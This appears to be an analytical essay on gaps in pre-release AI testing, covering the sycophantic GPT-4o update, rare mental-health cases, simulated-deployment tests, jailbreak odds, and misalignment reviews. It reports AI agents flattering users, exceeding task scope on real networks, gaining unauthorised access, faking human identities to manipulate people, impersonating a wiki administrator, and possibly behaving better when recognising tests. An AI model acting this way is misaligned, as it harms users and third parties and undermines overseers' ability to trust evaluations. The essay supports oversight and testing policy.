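On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it uncritically praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

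OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated tests generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the test results were good, and later admitted that this was a mistake.

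The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to reward the model in training, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone.

Reporting results separately by language, age and dialect would probably not have stopped this release, because OpenAI would have run the same tests on more groups and none of those tests measured flattery. If the model flattered everyone equally, the gap between groups would have been zero. Separating the results of the user trial might not have helped either, because a person with a delusion may give a thumbs-up to an answer that confirms it.

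A rule that developers must test for each behaviour their own specification prohibits could have worked. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's specification for its models has an entire section against sycophancy, so the rule would have applied here. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch.

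### Users whom no demographic list would include

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the shares of users who show signs of a mental health emergency or of unusual attachment to the model. The shares are tiny, but TechBriefly (2025) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million. The table converts the shares into numbers of people and gives the scores of two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

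| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Score, August version | Score, October version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

Some people appear in more than one row. The figures describe what people wrote and do not show that ChatGPT caused their distress. OpenAI defined the categories and did the counting itself.

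Breaking results down by age, sex or language would not isolate these users, and a random sample would rarely contain enough of them. In a random group of 1,000 users, there is about a 50% chance that nobody shows signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI would have to screen about 550,000 users to find 385 such people, the number needed for a 5-point margin of error in the earlier calculations.

Counting them is difficult too. If screening software recognised 99% of the people with these signs and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, then among a million users it would correctly flag 693 and wrongly flag 999. The estimated share would be 0.17% instead of the true 0.07%. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change its numbers significantly. If the software recognises distress less well in some languages, it will undercount the distressed people who write in them.

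OpenAI's new tests for mental health and emotional reliance probably overstate the improvement. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled poorly, which puts the older model at a disadvantage. Poor answers fell by 89% on the psychosis and mania test, from 73% of answers to 8%, but OpenAI estimates a fall of 65% in real conversations on difficult mental health topics. The standard for a poor answer is also somewhat uncertain, since the clinicians who judged the answers agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

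OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. Its later tests of GPT-6 Astra for teenagers covered emotional reliance. A rule could now name users with these problems as a group to cover, but developers learned how many there were from conversations with a product already on the market.

### Replaying real conversations before release

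OpenAI has since developed a method that does not need a list of groups. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, argue that most tests before release have too little coverage, are unrepresentative and are easy to recognise as tests. They instead take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off at a certain point. The new model then writes the next response, and the researchers count how often it does something undesirable.

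The test prompts therefore come from whoever was using the product, including people in distress and speakers of languages that no regulator listed. OpenAI compared the predictions for 20 categories of behaviour with what happened after three GPT-5-series releases. According to The Decoder, the method correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common 92% of the time. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5.

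The method cannot measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and a failure at that rate would still occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. In posts collected by PulseAugur, OpenAI says that traditional tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke failures, remain essential for rare or severe risks. The earlier part of each conversation also comes from the old model, so the method could miss a problem that builds up over a conversation with the new one. Even a common behaviour can go unnoticed if nobody thinks to count it, as happened with sycophancy.

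### The most a skilled user can obtain

An oximeter should work equally well for everyone. Equal service is the wrong aim when the question is whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because a single success may be enough. If a forbidden request succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 0.1%, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding.

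An average can also hide how easy a model is to attack. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer to 0.1% of test prompts. In model A, every prompt has a 0.1% chance of working. In model B, one prompt in a thousand works every time and the others never do, so anyone who finds the working prompt can reuse it and share it. Breaking the average down by group would not reveal this difference unless someone also looked at individual prompts.

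Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate the worst case across many queries from a small test. They measure how likely each test query is to produce a given behaviour, such as help with making a dangerous chemical. The highest probability in the sample rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so researchers can extrapolate to many more queries. The forecasts worked across up to three orders of magnitude, equivalent to predicting the results of a million queries from a thousand. But the method assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones, and an attacker may invent a new kind of query.

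Even skilled testers may lack tasks hard enough to show the limit of a model's capabilities. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find a quick upper bound on what it could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not set an upper bound. METR judged from other evidence that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. To set the bound by testing alone, METR would have needed harder tasks, and translating the existing ones into another language, such as Igbo, would not have helped.

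### Misbehaviour that depends on the situation

Misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, resembles oximeter bias even less. An oximeter's bias depends on the wearer's skin, but a model may misbehave with the same user in one situation and not in another.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an example in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that agents in AISI's testing created fake human identities and used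 them to manipulate people.

Nine in 43 is 21%, with an uncertainty range of about 11% to 35%. Even at the observed rate, a tester who ran the exercise five times would have a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The relevant conditions were a hard task, an open internet connection and missing safeguards, not the user's language, age or background. An ordinary chat test does not include all three conditions.

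*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. A coverage requirement could include internet access as a condition of use, but it could hardly specify access that the testers do not know about.

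Possible situations also far outnumber those on any list. If a model misbehaves in one situation in 100,000, a test of 10,000 randomly chosen situations has less than a 10% chance of including one where it does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which appears across many kinds of input, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some. One limitation it lists is that the context-dependent kind may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

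### How far present tests can rule it out

Anthropic concluded in that report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples it had withheld from the public version.

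The review is an expert judgement of evidence gathered by others. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. The review is therefore stronger evidence of gaps in the published argument than of danger from the models.

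METR (2026) had found similar weaknesses earlier, in March 2026. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. But its reviewers noted minor misaligned behaviours that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and thought the model might have behaved better in some tests because it recognised them. Their confidence in the risk conclusion was based partly on the model's weeks of public use without major incidents.

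These reviews suggest that much of the reassurance comes from outside the tests. Limited capability protects only temporarily, because developers are working to remove the limits. A few weeks of public use without reported problems are useful evidence against frequent and obvious misbehaviour, but weak evidence about rare situations or behaviour that nobody would notice. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the companies' alignment benchmarks.

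### The weakest language or setting

One reply is that coverage matters most for these severe risks, because an attacker can choose the language and the product in which the safeguards are weakest. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of forbidden requests in English and 12% in another language. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 10% chance of success in English and a 72% chance in the other language. A developer that tested only in English would badly underestimate the risk to everyone, including people who speak only English.

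This reply is largely right about safeguards. In the safety institutes' joint test, attempts to get round safeguards succeeded more often in several languages than in English, and Anthropic reported a much higher failure rate without the system prompt. It also means that, for weapons, a regulator should set a minimum standard for the weakest result. A limit on the gap between languages would let through a model whose safeguards were equally poor in every language.

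Language coverage matters less if a model is also less useful in the weak language, though an attacker might write the request in that language and ask for the answer in English. Gaps can also have causes other than language. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a classifier, software that screens conversations for dangerous content. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the disclosure led the company to raise its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. A thorough test before release would not have found a fault that arose afterwards.

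For misaligned behaviour, a rule that lists settings is more promising than one that lists languages. It could require tests with and without internet access, with and without safeguards, and on short and long tasks. With enough runs of each combination, these tests would probably catch behaviour as common as that in the AISI exercise, but they could miss behaviour with a rare trigger that nobody had listed. This does not apply to tests for the upper limit of a model's capabilities, where English is often enough.

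### Monitoring and incident reporting

Because no list will be complete, developers also need to watch how their systems behave in use. Researchers drew wide attention to oximeter bias by searching existing hospital records. OpenAI saw that something was wrong with GPT-4o after two days of monitoring early use and feedback. Software is also much easier to withdraw than medical devices that hospitals have already bought.

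Monitoring finds only the problems people look for, in the records they think to search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August 2026, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed one set of transcripts, and then found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It broadened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those without finding any new incident of similar severity. This search was far more thorough, but its result depends on how reliably one Claude model recognises misconduct by another.

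A reporting duty should cover incidents that developers discover in their own logs as well as complaints from users, because users will miss some problems. They may not notice flattery they enjoy or see what an agent does, just as nurses rarely knew that an oximeter reading was wrong.

A case from 2026 shows why incident disclosure should not be left to the developer. OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks, and some impersonated one of its administrators. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the incident many months before it became public. Earlier disclosure would have let other developers check their own agents for similar behaviour. METR (2025) had already recommended incident tracking in its October review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, but the recommendation was not binding.

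### Retesting and access for outsiders

A group result describes one version of a product. An oximeter's optics and calibration change little while a hospital owns it, so a good accuracy study remains informative for years. By contrast, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year by the time of the sycophantic update.

The 510(k) rule, which requires a new filing only after a significant change, would work poorly for AI if developers decided which changes were significant. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively, but later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". A better rule would require the cheap automated tests after every change to the model or its standing instructions, and the expensive ones after major changes or poor results.

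People can also change how they use a product. OpenAI observed that people were relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so a list of test conditions could go out of date even if the model stayed the same. Tests at release also miss models that a developer uses only internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally over a fixed four-week period. Regular assessments of this kind would cover changes between releases.

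Independent researchers did much to expose the problem with oximeters, and they did not need the manufacturers' permission. Outsiders can similarly buy access to a released AI model and test it in Yoruba. But they cannot see its conversation logs, internal versions or monitoring alarms unless the developer lets them.

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this private, but confidentiality can make a finding impossible to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so other experts might have read it differently.

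Cotra argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that scientists can draw their own conclusions and judge the evaluator's work. The argument is stronger when a company's account of an incident is disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress its models' intrusions were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, a statement it later walked back.

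Full publication is not always possible, but an access agreement can at least let evaluators say what is missing. METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.
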